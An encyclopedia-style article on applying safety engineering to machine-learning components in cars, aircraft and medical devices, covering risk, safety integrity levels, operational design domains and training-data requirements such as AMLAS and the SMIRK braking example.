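# Safety engineering for machine-learning components in safety-critical systems, and the culture gap with computer science

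## Safety engineering and trained models: the background

Safety engineering is the discipline of keeping machines such as aircraft, cars, railway signals and nuclear reactors from injuring people or damaging property and the environment. Machine learning fits a computer model to data so that it can make predictions, such as whether a photograph shows a pedestrian. The two fields meet in products that contain a learned component, which consists of a trained model and the software that prepares its input and handles its output. Developers do not write out the model's behaviour as rules, and the component is usually right, but not always. Safety engineers have long-standing methods for dealing with parts that can go wrong, but they developed those methods for switches, brakes and hand-written software.

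### Safety, risk and reliability

A safety-critical system is an engineered system whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. This is the definition in the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an expert committee's report on learned components in such systems. This sense of safety is narrower than "AI safety" in public debate, which also includes privacy, unfair decisions and economic inequality.

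Safety in this sense is a matter of degree. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so a rare reactor meltdown and a fairly common car crash can both be serious risks. The National Academies committee calls a system safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts for that use. No formula yields that level, so engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to settle it between them. It also changes with context. The same aircraft can have one tolerable risk in commercial service and another in military service.

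A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some circumstances. For example, the chapter *Safety* in a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on machine learning describes a delivery robot that drives too fast along a pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. A hazard is necessary for an accident but not sufficient, since the robot may meet nobody. Engineers can therefore add a safeguard between the hazard and the accident. A safeguard is a part of the system or its operation that prevents a component's error from becoming harm. Usage of "hazard" varies somewhat. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university course text, lists the rotating drum and the water as the hazards of a washing machine, and calls the door opening mid-cycle a "hazardous event".

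Reliability and safety are different properties, though people often treat them as one. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2016), Nancy Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something meets its stated requirements for a given time under given conditions. Her example of reliable parts in an unsafe system is the Mars Polar Lander. As expected, the lander's legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during descent. The onboard software interpreted these signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines. The lander crashed although neither the legs nor the software had failed, because the designers had not considered how the two would interact.

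A tank of flammable gas can be more reliable but less safe. Thicker walls burst less often, but they burst at a higher pressure, which makes the explosion worse. A tank with thinner walls and a valve that vents gas at high pressure is less reliable as a vessel but safer as a system. The *Safety* chapter applies the same reasoning to trained models. Accuracy and robustness to small changes in the input are both kinds of reliability. Improving them makes errors rarer but doesn't change what happens after an error.

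### From a hazard to a tested product

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, explains the method in a basic guide, IEC (2004), using a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade. The machine is simple enough to illustrate all the usual steps that the National Academies list for a functional safety assessment.

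Hazard analysis identifies what can go wrong. Here the hazard is a blade that keeps turning while the cover is open. The analysis might show that the brake must act before the cover has risen more than 5 mm, and that the blade must stop within one second.

Engineers assess risk by considering how severe an injury could be and how often people are exposed to the hazard. A failure could bruise a hand or amputate it, and operators might lift a machine's cover many times a day or less than once a month. The safeguard needs to be more dependable when the possible injury is severe or the exposure is frequent.

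The next step is mitigation. Engineers prefer to remove a hazard through the basic design, but this machine needs its blade, so they add an interlock. Lifting the cover trips a switch that cuts power to the motor and applies a brake. The engineers then write two kinds of safety requirements. The first specifies what the interlock must do, which is to stop the blade within one second when the cover rises 5 mm or more. The second specifies how dependably it must do so, which in IEC's example is "SIL2".

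A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade, set mainly by the severity of a failure, that determines how rigorous development must be. The equivalent is the ASIL in cars and the DAL in aircraft. The industrial scale has four grades, and Lundteigen gives the failure rates for each.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed (function needed less than once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (function needed more often) |
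|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

If operators lift the blade's cover every week, the right-hand column applies, and SIL 2 allows one dangerous failure in every one million to ten million hours. A thousand machines, each running 2,000 hours a year, run for two million hours a year in total, so the fleet may have between one interlock failure in five years and two a year. A failure would injure someone only if a hand was near the blade at the time.

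The integrity level governs working methods as well as failure rates. Lundteigen explains that the rates leave out some kinds of failure and rest on uncertain data and models, so the standard also prescribes how to write and check the software, with more demands at higher levels. These requirements matter a good deal for learned components because a model's errors come from how developers made it, not from physical wear.

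Engineers draw the process of design, building and checking as a V. The left arm runs down from the requirement to the details. For the blade, engineers might divide the one second into 0.1 seconds for the switch and circuit and 0.9 seconds for the brake, then design each part to meet its limit. They build the parts at the bottom of the V. The right arm runs back up through tests, each of which checks the work against the matching level on the left. Engineers test the brake alone against 0.9 seconds, then the assembled interlock against one second, and finally the complete machine. The purpose is to find mistakes early, because a wrong requirement costs far more to correct after the machine exists.

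Verification means checking that engineers built the system to its specification, which here takes only a stopwatch. Validation means checking that they specified the right system. Someone who watches operators clean the machine might find that they reach in from the side without lifting the cover, which no test of the brake would reveal. A specification error of this kind destroyed the Mars lander.

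After delivery, the owner maintains the interlock by testing it at intervals, recording failures and recalculating the failure rate. If the rate is higher than the requirement allows, the owner tests more often or replaces parts. In many industries the developer also assembles the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### How developers train and score a model

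Suppose the manufacturer now wants to remove the cover. It mounts a camera above the blade, and a model that detects hands triggers the same brake. The manufacturer would usually train the model by supervised learning, which uses examples whose correct answers are known.

Developers collect photographs of the work area, and people label each one "hand" or "no hand". The model is a mathematical function *f* that turns a photograph *x* into an answer. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, the parameters *θ*, of which a large neural network has millions or billions. A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each answer according to how far it departs from the label *y*. Training is a procedure that changes the parameters step by step to make the average penalty over all *n* training photographs small:

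L(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

Training rarely brings this average to zero. The National Academies committee points out that even if it did, the model could still be wrong about new photographs. Developers therefore set aside some labelled photographs before training and run the finished model on this held-out test set. The share of correct answers is the model's accuracy, the figure that machine-learning papers and product teams usually compare.

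Accuracy is an average, so a high score can hide a dangerous gap. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 photographs of hands, ten of them in grey gloves, and the model misses only those ten. It detects 99 percent of hands but gives no protection to an operator in grey gloves. Training tends to produce this result because ten photographs in a thousand contribute little to the average loss. The National Academies committee describes how statistical learning reaches a low overall error rate by performing worse on rare cases in exchange for performing better on common ones.

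The standard theory behind the test score also assumes that the training data, the test data and the inputs in use are all samples from one fixed probability distribution, so that tomorrow's photographs will be the same mix as yesterday's. If the manufacturer sells the machine to a factory where half the workers wear grey gloves, the model detects 50 percent of hands instead of 99, although its parameters have not changed. This mismatch between the training data and the inputs in use is called distribution shift. According to the National Academies, it is a frequent problem when developers train a medical imaging system on data from a university hospital and the system is then used at a hospital with very different patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas.

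Such a model is also hard to fit into the V because its development started from photographs, whereas the interlock's started from a written requirement in millimetres and seconds. The training data specify the system only implicitly, which Lundteigen gives as one reason why the current edition of the general functional safety standard, from 2010, does not permit artificial intelligence in safety functions.

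### Parts that break and parts that are not good enough

If the cable to the camera snaps, the system has failed in the ordinary sense, because something that worked has stopped working. When the model misses a grey glove, nothing has broken. The camera delivers a clear picture and the software runs as its developers built it, but the component is not good enough for the situation.

Leveson illustrates the distinction with a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. Nobody would say the brakes failed, because they weren't designed to stop a car in that distance. Failure is always relative to a requirement, so where nobody has stated or assumed one, no behaviour counts as a failure. On this definition, if a model's developers set out only to make it as accurate as possible, it has not failed when it does not detect a hand, however bad the injury.

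The car industry has a separate term for the problem, "functional insufficiencies". The ISO standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) uses it for specifications that are wrong or incomplete, and for parts that perform less well than the situation requires. In the standard's introduction, ISO requires the absence of unreasonable risk from both these insufficiencies and failures.

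The remedies differ too. A second camera running the same model protects the operator if a cable snaps, but it does not help with the glove, because both copies of the model miss it. Leveson argues more generally that duplicating components worked well for electromechanical equipment but is ineffective against accidents that arise from software. Most of the difficulty with learned components comes from failures like the missed glove, in which nothing has broken. The hardware they run on does sometimes break, but safety engineers already know how to handle that.

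### Where learned components sit now

At the end of 2024, the National Academies committee counted self-driving vehicles, avionics and medical imaging among the safety-critical uses of deep learning, which is machine learning with large neural networks.

In cars, trained models are used mainly for perception. A typical self-driving car design has eight separate vision components for different sensors and detection tasks, according to the National Academies. Software combines their outputs, plans a path, and then controls the steering and brakes. Some of these later stages may also use trained models. If the vision components miss a pedestrian, the car can therefore hit that person within seconds, without anyone having checked the models' output.

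In medical imaging, a model classifies an X-ray, CT or MRI scan, and a clinician may then act on the result. The software does not act on the patient directly, but a wrong classification can still lead to the wrong treatment.

The committee's aviation examples are avionics, the electronic systems aboard an aircraft, and unmanned aerial vehicles. Any learned component in an airliner becomes part of a system that is already very safe. The fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. According to the National Academies, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years at that rate before a fatal accident.

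### The National Academies report

The National Academies are private institutions that advise the United States on science, engineering and medicine. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded the study, and George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania who works on control theory and robotics, chaired the committee. The National Academies list ten members who served to the end, including Thomas Dietterich, a pioneer of machine learning, and Jonathan How, who works on planning and learning in aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Robert Griffin, who directs product safety at IBM, is the only one of the ten whose National Academies biography describes a career in product safety and its standards. Machine learning, robotics and control are much better represented, which may affect how the committee describes safety engineers' thinking.

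The committee considered only physical harm from systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, and did not study chatbots. It also left out cybersecurity and did not fully cover the human operator, though it called both important. Its account stops at the end of 2024. Its claims about what particular models can do have aged faster than its description of engineering practice, which changes slowly.

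The leading finding of the National Academies report is that the machine-learning and safety-engineering communities have different methods, standards and cultures, and must reconcile them if machine learning is to reach its potential for performance and safety. The committee based this finding on expert briefings and its members' own experience, so it is an informed judgement, not a measurement of how either community behaves. Dietterich said that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy, while people who build safety-critical systems worry about the worst case (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*).

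## The operational design domain: stating where a system may be used

Average accuracy and worst-case error both depend on which cases are included. Safety engineers decide this early by writing down the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a system or learned component has to work. For the camera used to detect hands near a blade, the ODD might include bare hands, gloves of certain colours, a clean lens and light between 300 and 1,000 lux. The manufacturer has to show that the model detects gloves of every listed colour, and if grey is not listed, the factory must not issue grey gloves.

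### Definitions in cars, aircraft and medicine

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from driving automation. The engineering association SAE International defines it in standard J3016 as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a feature of one, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include weather, geography, time of day and features of the road or traffic. Each feature can have its own ODD, so one car may have several, such as dry motorways for one feature and car parks for another. The definition concerns what engineers intended, so a car may happen to drive competently outside its ODD. It may also drive badly inside it, which counts against the developer.

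*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), defines an operational domain (OD) for the whole system and an ODD for the learned component inside it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that what a car engineer calls an ODD is therefore close to what EASA calls an OD. EASA separates the two because a system-level description is too coarse for choosing training data. A pilot needs to know whether the system works in fog, but the model's developers also need to know the brightness and contrast of the camera's images and how much vibration blurs them.

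EASA's ODD gives a range for each parameter and a distribution, which is how often each value occurs. The component's range can be narrower than the system's, for instance if the model needs better weather than the aircraft does. Another part of the system then has to do the component's job in worse weather. Occasionally the component's range is wider, because training on a wider range can improve the model's performance.

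In medicine, a device's intended use is similar to an operational design domain. The maker states it, including the condition that the device detects or treats and the patients it is for. For example, the intended use could be finding suspected nodules in chest CT scans of adults. This specifies the task and the patient population, but not the scanner model, the radiation dose or the mix of patients unless the maker adds them.

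### How engineers write an ODD

ISO 34503, a 2023 standard for automated driving, provides a table format that Werner and colleagues adapt for aviation. The standard's groups are scenery (whatever stays in place), environment (weather and similar conditions), and dynamic elements (other road users and the system itself). For a learned component, they add a group for influences from the surrounding equipment, and columns for the distribution and the sensor. The table below applies the format to an imaginary pedestrian detector on a driverless shuttle.

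| Group | Attribute | Status | Values | Distribution | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | Included | Town streets | 80% two-lane, 20% one-lane | Map |
| Scenery | Railway crossings | Excluded | All | None | Map |
| Environment | Rainfall | Included | 0 to 5 mm per hour | Dry 90% of the time | Rain gauge |
| Environment | Light at street level | Included | 50 lux or more | Above 1,000 lux 85% of the time | Light meter |
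| Dynamic elements | Shuttle's speed | Included | 0 to 30 km/h | Average 18 km/h | Wheel sensor |
| Equipment | Blur from vibration | Included | Up to 2 pixels | Below 1 pixel 95% of the time | Camera |

In the table, "included" means that the system works at those values in every combination with the other included values. "Excluded" means that nobody may operate the system under that condition. Developers assume that any attribute missing from the table has no effect on the system, and they must check that assumption.

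Under the rule about combinations, this table commits the developer to handling rain of 5 mm per hour, light of 50 lux and a speed of 30 km/h all at once. If the detector works in rain or poor light but not both together, the engineers need to add a line that excludes rain above 2 mm per hour when the light is below 200 lux.

Engineers then divide the domain into scenarios, because hazards differ between them. A scenario fixes some of the parameters and describes what happens, such as a right turn across a crosswalk. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, give the example of driving on a rainy night, defined as between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. with rainfall and cloud cover above zero. A test engineer turns such ranges into a concrete scenario by choosing a starting value for each parameter. Dietterich (2025),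 in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, lists defining the ODD and dividing it into scenarios as the first steps of traditional safety engineering, followed by a hazard analysis for each scenario.

### The flight envelope and its missing corners

A flight envelope is the set of combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft may fly. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which engineers assign part of the envelope to a learned component for take-off. The component's ODD runs from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (the Mach number is the ratio of airspeed to the local speed of sound), and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it.

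The developers have too little training data from below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. A take-off at 500 feet below sea level is then inside the component's ODD but outside the model's, and the rest of the component has to keep that input away from the model. Kaakai and colleagues then suppose that operators use the system on heavy cargo aircraft, which often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Either the manufacturer meant to rule out cargo aircraft, or it missed a requirement and the range should extend to Mach 0.5.

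On a graph of speed against altitude, two independent ranges form a rectangle, which includes combinations that never occur. For example, an aircraft at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet would be standing on a runway higher than any airport's. Kaakai and colleagues therefore draw the domain as an irregular pentagon.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, measured how badly independent ranges can fit. Their case is VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Three parameters describe an encounter:

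- the height difference, up to 1,500 feet either way
- the aircraft's own rate of climb or descent, up to 3,200 feet per minute
- the time *τ* until the two aircraft are closest, up to 60 seconds

Stefani and colleagues cut these ranges into 100, 32 and 60 steps, which gives 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations.

Many of the combinations cannot end in a collision. A near collision requires a height difference of less than 100 feet. If the other aircraft flies level, the gap can close by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53.3 feet per second. The largest height difference that still matters is therefore

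h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 τ)

With six seconds left, this comes to 420 feet, so an aircraft 1,000 feet above is no threat, even though six seconds and 1,000 feet are both within their ranges. This bound removes about a fifth of the combinations. Stefani and colleagues also removed encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. These were about half of the remaining combinations, and removing them left 76,416.

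Leaving out the diverging encounters is harder to justify. A wrong advisory to climb back towards the other aircraft would create a danger where none existed, and a developer who had dropped these encounters would not look for that mistake.

Checking one parameter at a time also hides gaps. One hundred well-chosen encounters could reach every step of every range but fill only 100 of the 192,000 combinations, or 0.05 percent. Stefani and colleagues had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier work, which covered 2,001 of the 76,416 relevant combinations, or 2.6 percent. Nobody had designed those earlier runs to cover the domain, so the figure is little evidence about VerticalCAS itself, but it does show that a large dataset can leave most of a domain empty.

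A description can also omit a parameter. The speed of sound rises with air temperature, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. In the take-off example, the ODD has no temperature parameter, so at 14,000 feet and Mach 0.3 the model produces a response that would suit Mach 0.225. Kaakai and colleagues call such an input a novelty. It lies inside the ODD as written but would lie outside if the engineers had included the missing parameter.

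### Words and pixels

People usually state operating conditions in words, such as "light rain" or "dusk". A vision model receives only pixel values, and no fixed rule maps these descriptions to pixel values. Light rain may barely change an image, or a single drop on the lens may hide a pedestrian. The drop can also cause blur that resembles the effect of vibration or dirt. At dusk, an image's brightness depends on exposure time, street lamps and headlights as well as the sun.

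Some words can be replaced with measurements. Stefani and colleagues suggest replacing the time of day with ranges of illuminance, the amount of light that falls on a surface. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railway applications, describes experts who set limits for photographs of a part, specifying the brightness, a rotation of up to 30 degrees either way and a shift of up to 5 mm. Limits like these suit a camera that photographs one kind of object, but a street scene has no standard position from which to measure a shift.

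EASA accepts that engineers must define some computer vision parameters by their meaning, and asks experts to review those definitions. Werner and colleagues add that weather may be present in a camera's data only indirectly. In that case, developers have to record the weather while they collect pictures, even if the model never receives that record. Otherwise they cannot tell which conditions the pictures represent.

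A vision system therefore has two boundaries, one set by conditions in the world and one by its training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on vision-based aircraft landing, warns that they do not always match. For example, a rain gauge can show an acceptable value while the camera image resembles nothing in the training data. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) calls for a system architecture that ensures each input is both within the defined ODD and consistent with the data that developers considered in training. Detectors that run during operation would perform the second check.

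### Deriving the domain from data

Where experts cannot write the domain down, records of past operation may reveal some of it. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, construct an ODD from such records. Each recorded state becomes an anchor point, surrounded by a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x) that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. Isolated anchors get narrower bells, so a stray record has little influence. A single score combines all *N* bells:

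α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

If two nearby anchors give a new state 0.6 and 0.5, its score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The state counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Developers decide what share of valid states they are willing to exclude by mistake, say 10 percent, and choose the threshold that excludes that share of the records they have set aside. If they also have examples from outside the domain, they shrink the bells that contribute most to those examples' scores until the scores are close to zero.

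Christensen and colleagues tested the method on a vertical and a horizontal collision-avoidance system whose domains they already knew, using 622,110 and 385,925 anchor points and a million test states. More than 99 percent of the states the method placed inside the ODD were inside it. If the method had accepted every state, that figure would have been 79 percent for the vertical system and 74 percent for the horizontal one. But with the 10 percent setting, the method recognised only 59 percent of the valid test states for the vertical system and 46 percent for the horizontal one, because the records did not cover large parts of the known domains.

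They also compared it with the convex hull, a simpler method that fits a boundary around the records like a stretched rubber band and so includes any hole in the middle. To test this, they removed a region from the vertical data and checked points inside it. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55 percent of these points, and the new method 4 percent. The new method's error rate fell to about half a percent when it had examples from the removed region to learn from.

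These errors are mostly on the cautious side, which is tolerable if pilots can fall back on ordinary procedures. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the method finds where records are dense, not where operation is safe. If pilots often fly a dangerous manoeuvre, the method includes it in the ODD. The aviation test also used only a handful of physical quantities and no images, so it does not address the problem of relating a condition such as dusk to pixels. Christensen and colleagues offer the method as a supplement to expert knowledge.

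### Four hard cases

Suppose a company starts running knee-high delivery robots on the streets where the shuttle drives. The shuttle's table permits those streets and does not mention robots. The rule for missing attributes puts the robots inside the ODD, so the developer has in effect promised that they make no difference. If the detector misses them, they are a novelty in Kaakai and colleagues' sense. Adding an exclusion would not help much, because the developer cannot keep other companies' robots off a public street. The developer would have to retrain the detector or withdraw the shuttle from those streets.

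The shuttle may operate in rain of up to 5 mm per hour, but it cannot switch itself off in traffic if the rain exceeds that limit mid-journey. If rain can intensify by 1 mm per hour every minute and the shuttle needs two minutes to reach a safe stopping place, it has to start pulling over at 3 mm per hour, or the detector has to work in rain of up to 7 mm per hour. Werner and colleagues ask developers to describe scenarios outside the designed conditions as well, so that the fallback measures are clear to everyone involved.

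Distribution shift can take a hospital scanner out of its domain. Suppose a health service moves a scanner and its diagnostic model to another hospital, where the staff use the same settings for the same intended use. If the ODD consists only of ranges, such as ages 18 to 90, the new patients are inside it, even though their mix may be very different. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 percent accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 percent. With the actual proportions in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, accuracy is 90.7 percent. The same arithmetic applies to a model that detects a disease more easily in younger patients than in older ones, which is why EASA wants distributions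 as well as ranges.

A distribution can mislead developers about rare situations, though. A person carrying a large mirror across a town street is inside the shuttle's ODD, even if this rarely happens. Wiesbrock wants test cases in proportion to how often situations occur, so the test set may contain no mirrors. Stefani and colleagues require at least one test for every relevant combination of parameters, however unlikely, but this helps only if some parameter distinguishes a person carrying a mirror from an ordinary pedestrian. Rare situations inside the ODD cause problems in service. In 2025, for example, Waymo's driverless taxis passed stopped school buses.

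### Why a safety claim needs an ODD

The accuracy figures of 94, 86 and 90.7 percent all describe the same classifier, and all are correct. "This classifier is 90 percent accurate" is neither true nor false until someone states the mix of animals. Claims about safety work in the same way, because the probability of a harm depends on how often the system meets each condition:

P(harm) = P(scenario 1) · P(harm in scenario 1) + … + P(scenario k) · P(harm in scenario k)

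Without an ODD, nobody knows which scenarios belong in the sum or how much weight each one has. A car that is very safe when parked with its brakes on may not be safe on an icy mountain road. *EASA Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), an EASA paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities, therefore describes assurance as evidence of safe and reliable performance within the system's "declared operational domain".

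A worst-case analysis also needs limits on the operating conditions. Without them, the worst case for any camera is total darkness, in which every vision system fails. "Wherever people drive" is itself a very broad ODD, and a developer who claimed that a car was safe there would have to support the claim with evidence from snowstorms and unlit tracks.

A developer can make a claim less sensitive to the mix by stating an error rate for each scenario. The claim that Wiesbrock's classifier is at least 85 percent accurate for either animal holds whatever the proportion of cats, provided that each kind of animal stays the same. Dietterich recommends a version of this approach for learned components, with data deliberately collected in every scenario. This approach still requires a list of scenarios, and therefore an ODD.

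### Can anyone describe an open environment?

There is no complete list of what may appear on a public street. Even for listed parameters, the number of combinations grows very fast as parameters are added. VerticalCAS has five parameters, and Stefani and colleagues count 55,296,000 combinations before they fix two of them at a single value each. Twenty parameters with ten steps each would give 10²⁰ combinations. Werner and colleagues regard an operational domain as complete only if it includes every attribute that matters for safety, and it is difficult to see how anyone could confirm this for a city.

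Part of the objection is mistaken, because an ODD sets limits rather than listing situations. A limit such as "no faster than 30 km/h" covers countless situations that nobody has to imagine. Limits also let developers simplify the environment. A shuttle on one fenced route encounters far fewer unexpected situations than a taxi that serves a whole city, though it is also less useful.

Wiesbrock proposes a way to describe large domains without specifying every combination of attributes. Engineers state how often each attribute occurs and how the attributes depend on one another, for instance that it is warmer in summer than in winter. An algorithm then computes a full probability model from which testers can draw cases. The method does not help with attributes that nobody has thought of.

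The usual way to handle those is to revise the domain definition. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), on farm machinery, recommends adding new attributes in each round of verification without merging them into old ones, so that the history remains traceable. Kaakai and colleagues likewise expect testing and experience in service to expose missing parameters. But on a public road, a missing attribute may first come to light when someone is injured. Dietterich therefore wants organisations to count anomalies and near misses, which can reveal a new kind of failure before it does harm, but adds that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty.

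These replies justify writing an ODD for an open environment, but they do not show that any such ODD is complete. A developer whose system operates on public roads should expect some unanticipated situations and needs safeguards that still work in them.

### General-purpose models

The problem is more extreme for general-purpose AI models, which people use for anything from translation to programming. Dietterich observes that they have no defined ODD except in narrow applications. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, similarly argued in 2023 that without a defined operating envelope, a general model has too many possible uses, and so too many possible harms, for anyone to assess its safety. A company that uses such a model for one task, such as reading the dials on a particular kind of pump, can still write an ODD for that product and test the product within it.

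## Training data in place of a written specification

An ODD specifies where a component must work, but not what it must do there. One written sentence was enough to specify what the blade's interlock must do. A component that detects pedestrians needs a description of what a pedestrian looks like, and nobody knows how to write a complete one.

### The argument

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, gave an early statement of the problem. ISO 26262 is the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Their argument has four steps:

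1. The standard assumes that engineers specify a component's behaviour fully and verify each level of the design against the level above. An assessor can then trace any part of the software to a safety requirement and the hazard behind it.
2. Complete rules for recognising a pedestrian do not exist.
3. Developers supply a training set instead, so the examples act as the specification.
4. A training set is always incomplete, so it is unclear how anyone could give assurance that the component always deals with the hazard.

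The argument depends on the claim that no complete rules exist. Salay and colleagues take this claim from psychological research, which suggests that rules only partly capture people's everyday categories and that examples must supply the rest. Defining a person as "an upright figure with two legs", for instance, leaves out wheelchair users and includes shop dummies. Salay and colleagues say that functions that recognise such categories may be "inherently unspecifiable", and that this kind of perception may require machine learning, since a programmer would need the same missing rules.

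Engineers can still write down some of the specification. "Identify pedestrians" is a usable high-level requirement, which they can trace to the hazard of hitting someone. Partial rules also help. For example, if no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall, the software can discard any taller detection.

Nobody tests conventional software completely either, but a reviewer can read the code to see what it does with an untested input. A trained model has no such code to read. A small camera image of 752 by 480 pixels has 360,960 pixels, so even in pure black and white there are 2^360,960 possible images. Developers can label only a tiny fraction of them, and for the rest they rely on what the National Academies committee describes as a form of smoothness. If the training set shows pedestrians at 20 and 30 metres, for example, developers expect the model to respond sensibly to one at 25.

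### What has changed since 2017

Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO relax the demand for a complete specification where none is possible, and require a specification of the training set. They also assessed the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 lists for individual software units. About 40 percent of these, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, did not apply to a trained model. In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki followed this with *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, which adapts each requirement in the standard's software part to supervised learning and proposes new requirements where the standard has gaps.

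Standards bodies have moved in the same direction. Under the 2022 ISO standard on the safety of the intended functionality, developers should look for insufficiencies in the specification of machine learning, and newer automotive standards address learned components directly. But Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues complain in *The ML FMEA* (2025) that the standards call for rigour without prescribing techniques. Nobody has found the missing rules for specifying a pedestrian, so engineers now write requirements for the data instead.

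### Found data and designed data

In the usual pipeline, as Dietterich describes it, developers combine data from as many sources as possible, often using data that others collected for another purpose. Suppose the makers of the driverless shuttle buy dashboard video that a taxi company recorded for insurance claims. The taxis work mostly around the station and rarely pass a school. The developers split the pictures at random into training and test sets, so both sets have few pictures taken near schools, and the test score does not reveal the gap.

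The National Academies committee recommends starting from scenarios. For each scenario and each learned component, designers specify how much data they need and the dimensions of variability, the ways the data must differ. They usually have to collect some data and train a trial model first to find out how variable the scenario is. The table below shows what a specification might contain for the shuttle's right turn across a crosswalk. The amounts are invented, and the right amounts depend on how low the error rate must be.

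| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Dimensions of variability | Pedestrian's height, clothing, speed and direction; light; rain; share of the body hidden by parked cars |
| Amount | 20,000 pictures, including at least 1,000 with both rain and light below 200 lux |
| Labelling rules | Draw the box around every visible part of the person; mark doubtful figures "unclear" |
| Verification data | 5,000 pictures of other people on other streets, collected by a separate team |

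The committee wants the verification team to write its own data requirements. If several teams independently arrive at similar requirements, that suggests the requirements are valid.

### Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance

A research programme at the University of York developed a detailed method for this, published as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Under AMLAS, developers write data requirements of four kinds:

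- Relevance is how closely the data must match the intended domain. For a model that reads X-rays in British hospitals, the images should be representative of the machines in use there.
- Completeness is how much of the domain the data must cover. A car that drives at all hours needs pictures in sunlight, under cloud, by headlight on rural roads and under street lamps.
- Accuracy mainly concerns the labels. If a model has to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, the people who label the pictures need to know which point of the body counts. AMLAS suggests the point nearest the roadway.
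- Balance is how the samples are distributed. DeepMind trained a model to detect acute kidney failure on data in which 93.6 percent of patients were male, although doctors would use it for women too.

Developers then check the data against these requirements. The AMLAS example is a component that sorts road signs into 43 classes, at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of occlusion (how much of the sign is hidden). That gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might find no picture of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. AMLAS accepts that most practical systems will have such gaps, and requires developers to identify them and explain why they are tolerable. An assessor can dispute the explanation, but AMLAS gives no measure of how good it has to be.

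The method also requires three separate data sets. Developers build the model with development data and try it on internal test data. The verification data, whose contents the developers must not know, is used only once they consider the model ready for release. If they knew which picture the model had failed on, they could add it to the training set and fix that error without fixing others of the same kind. The people who collect verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail, such as a combination of fog, ice and an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road.

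### A complete example: SMIRK

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied AMLAS from beginning to end and published the code, the data and the safety case. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that do not resemble the training data. Simple rules then remove absurd results such as flying pedestrians, and the car brakes if the detection passes both checks.

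The ODD is deliberately limited to a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with a car travelling at up to 70 km/h and no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. The hazard analysis identified two hazards: SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake for something else. Braking for something else can also be fatal because the driver has no chance to counteract it.

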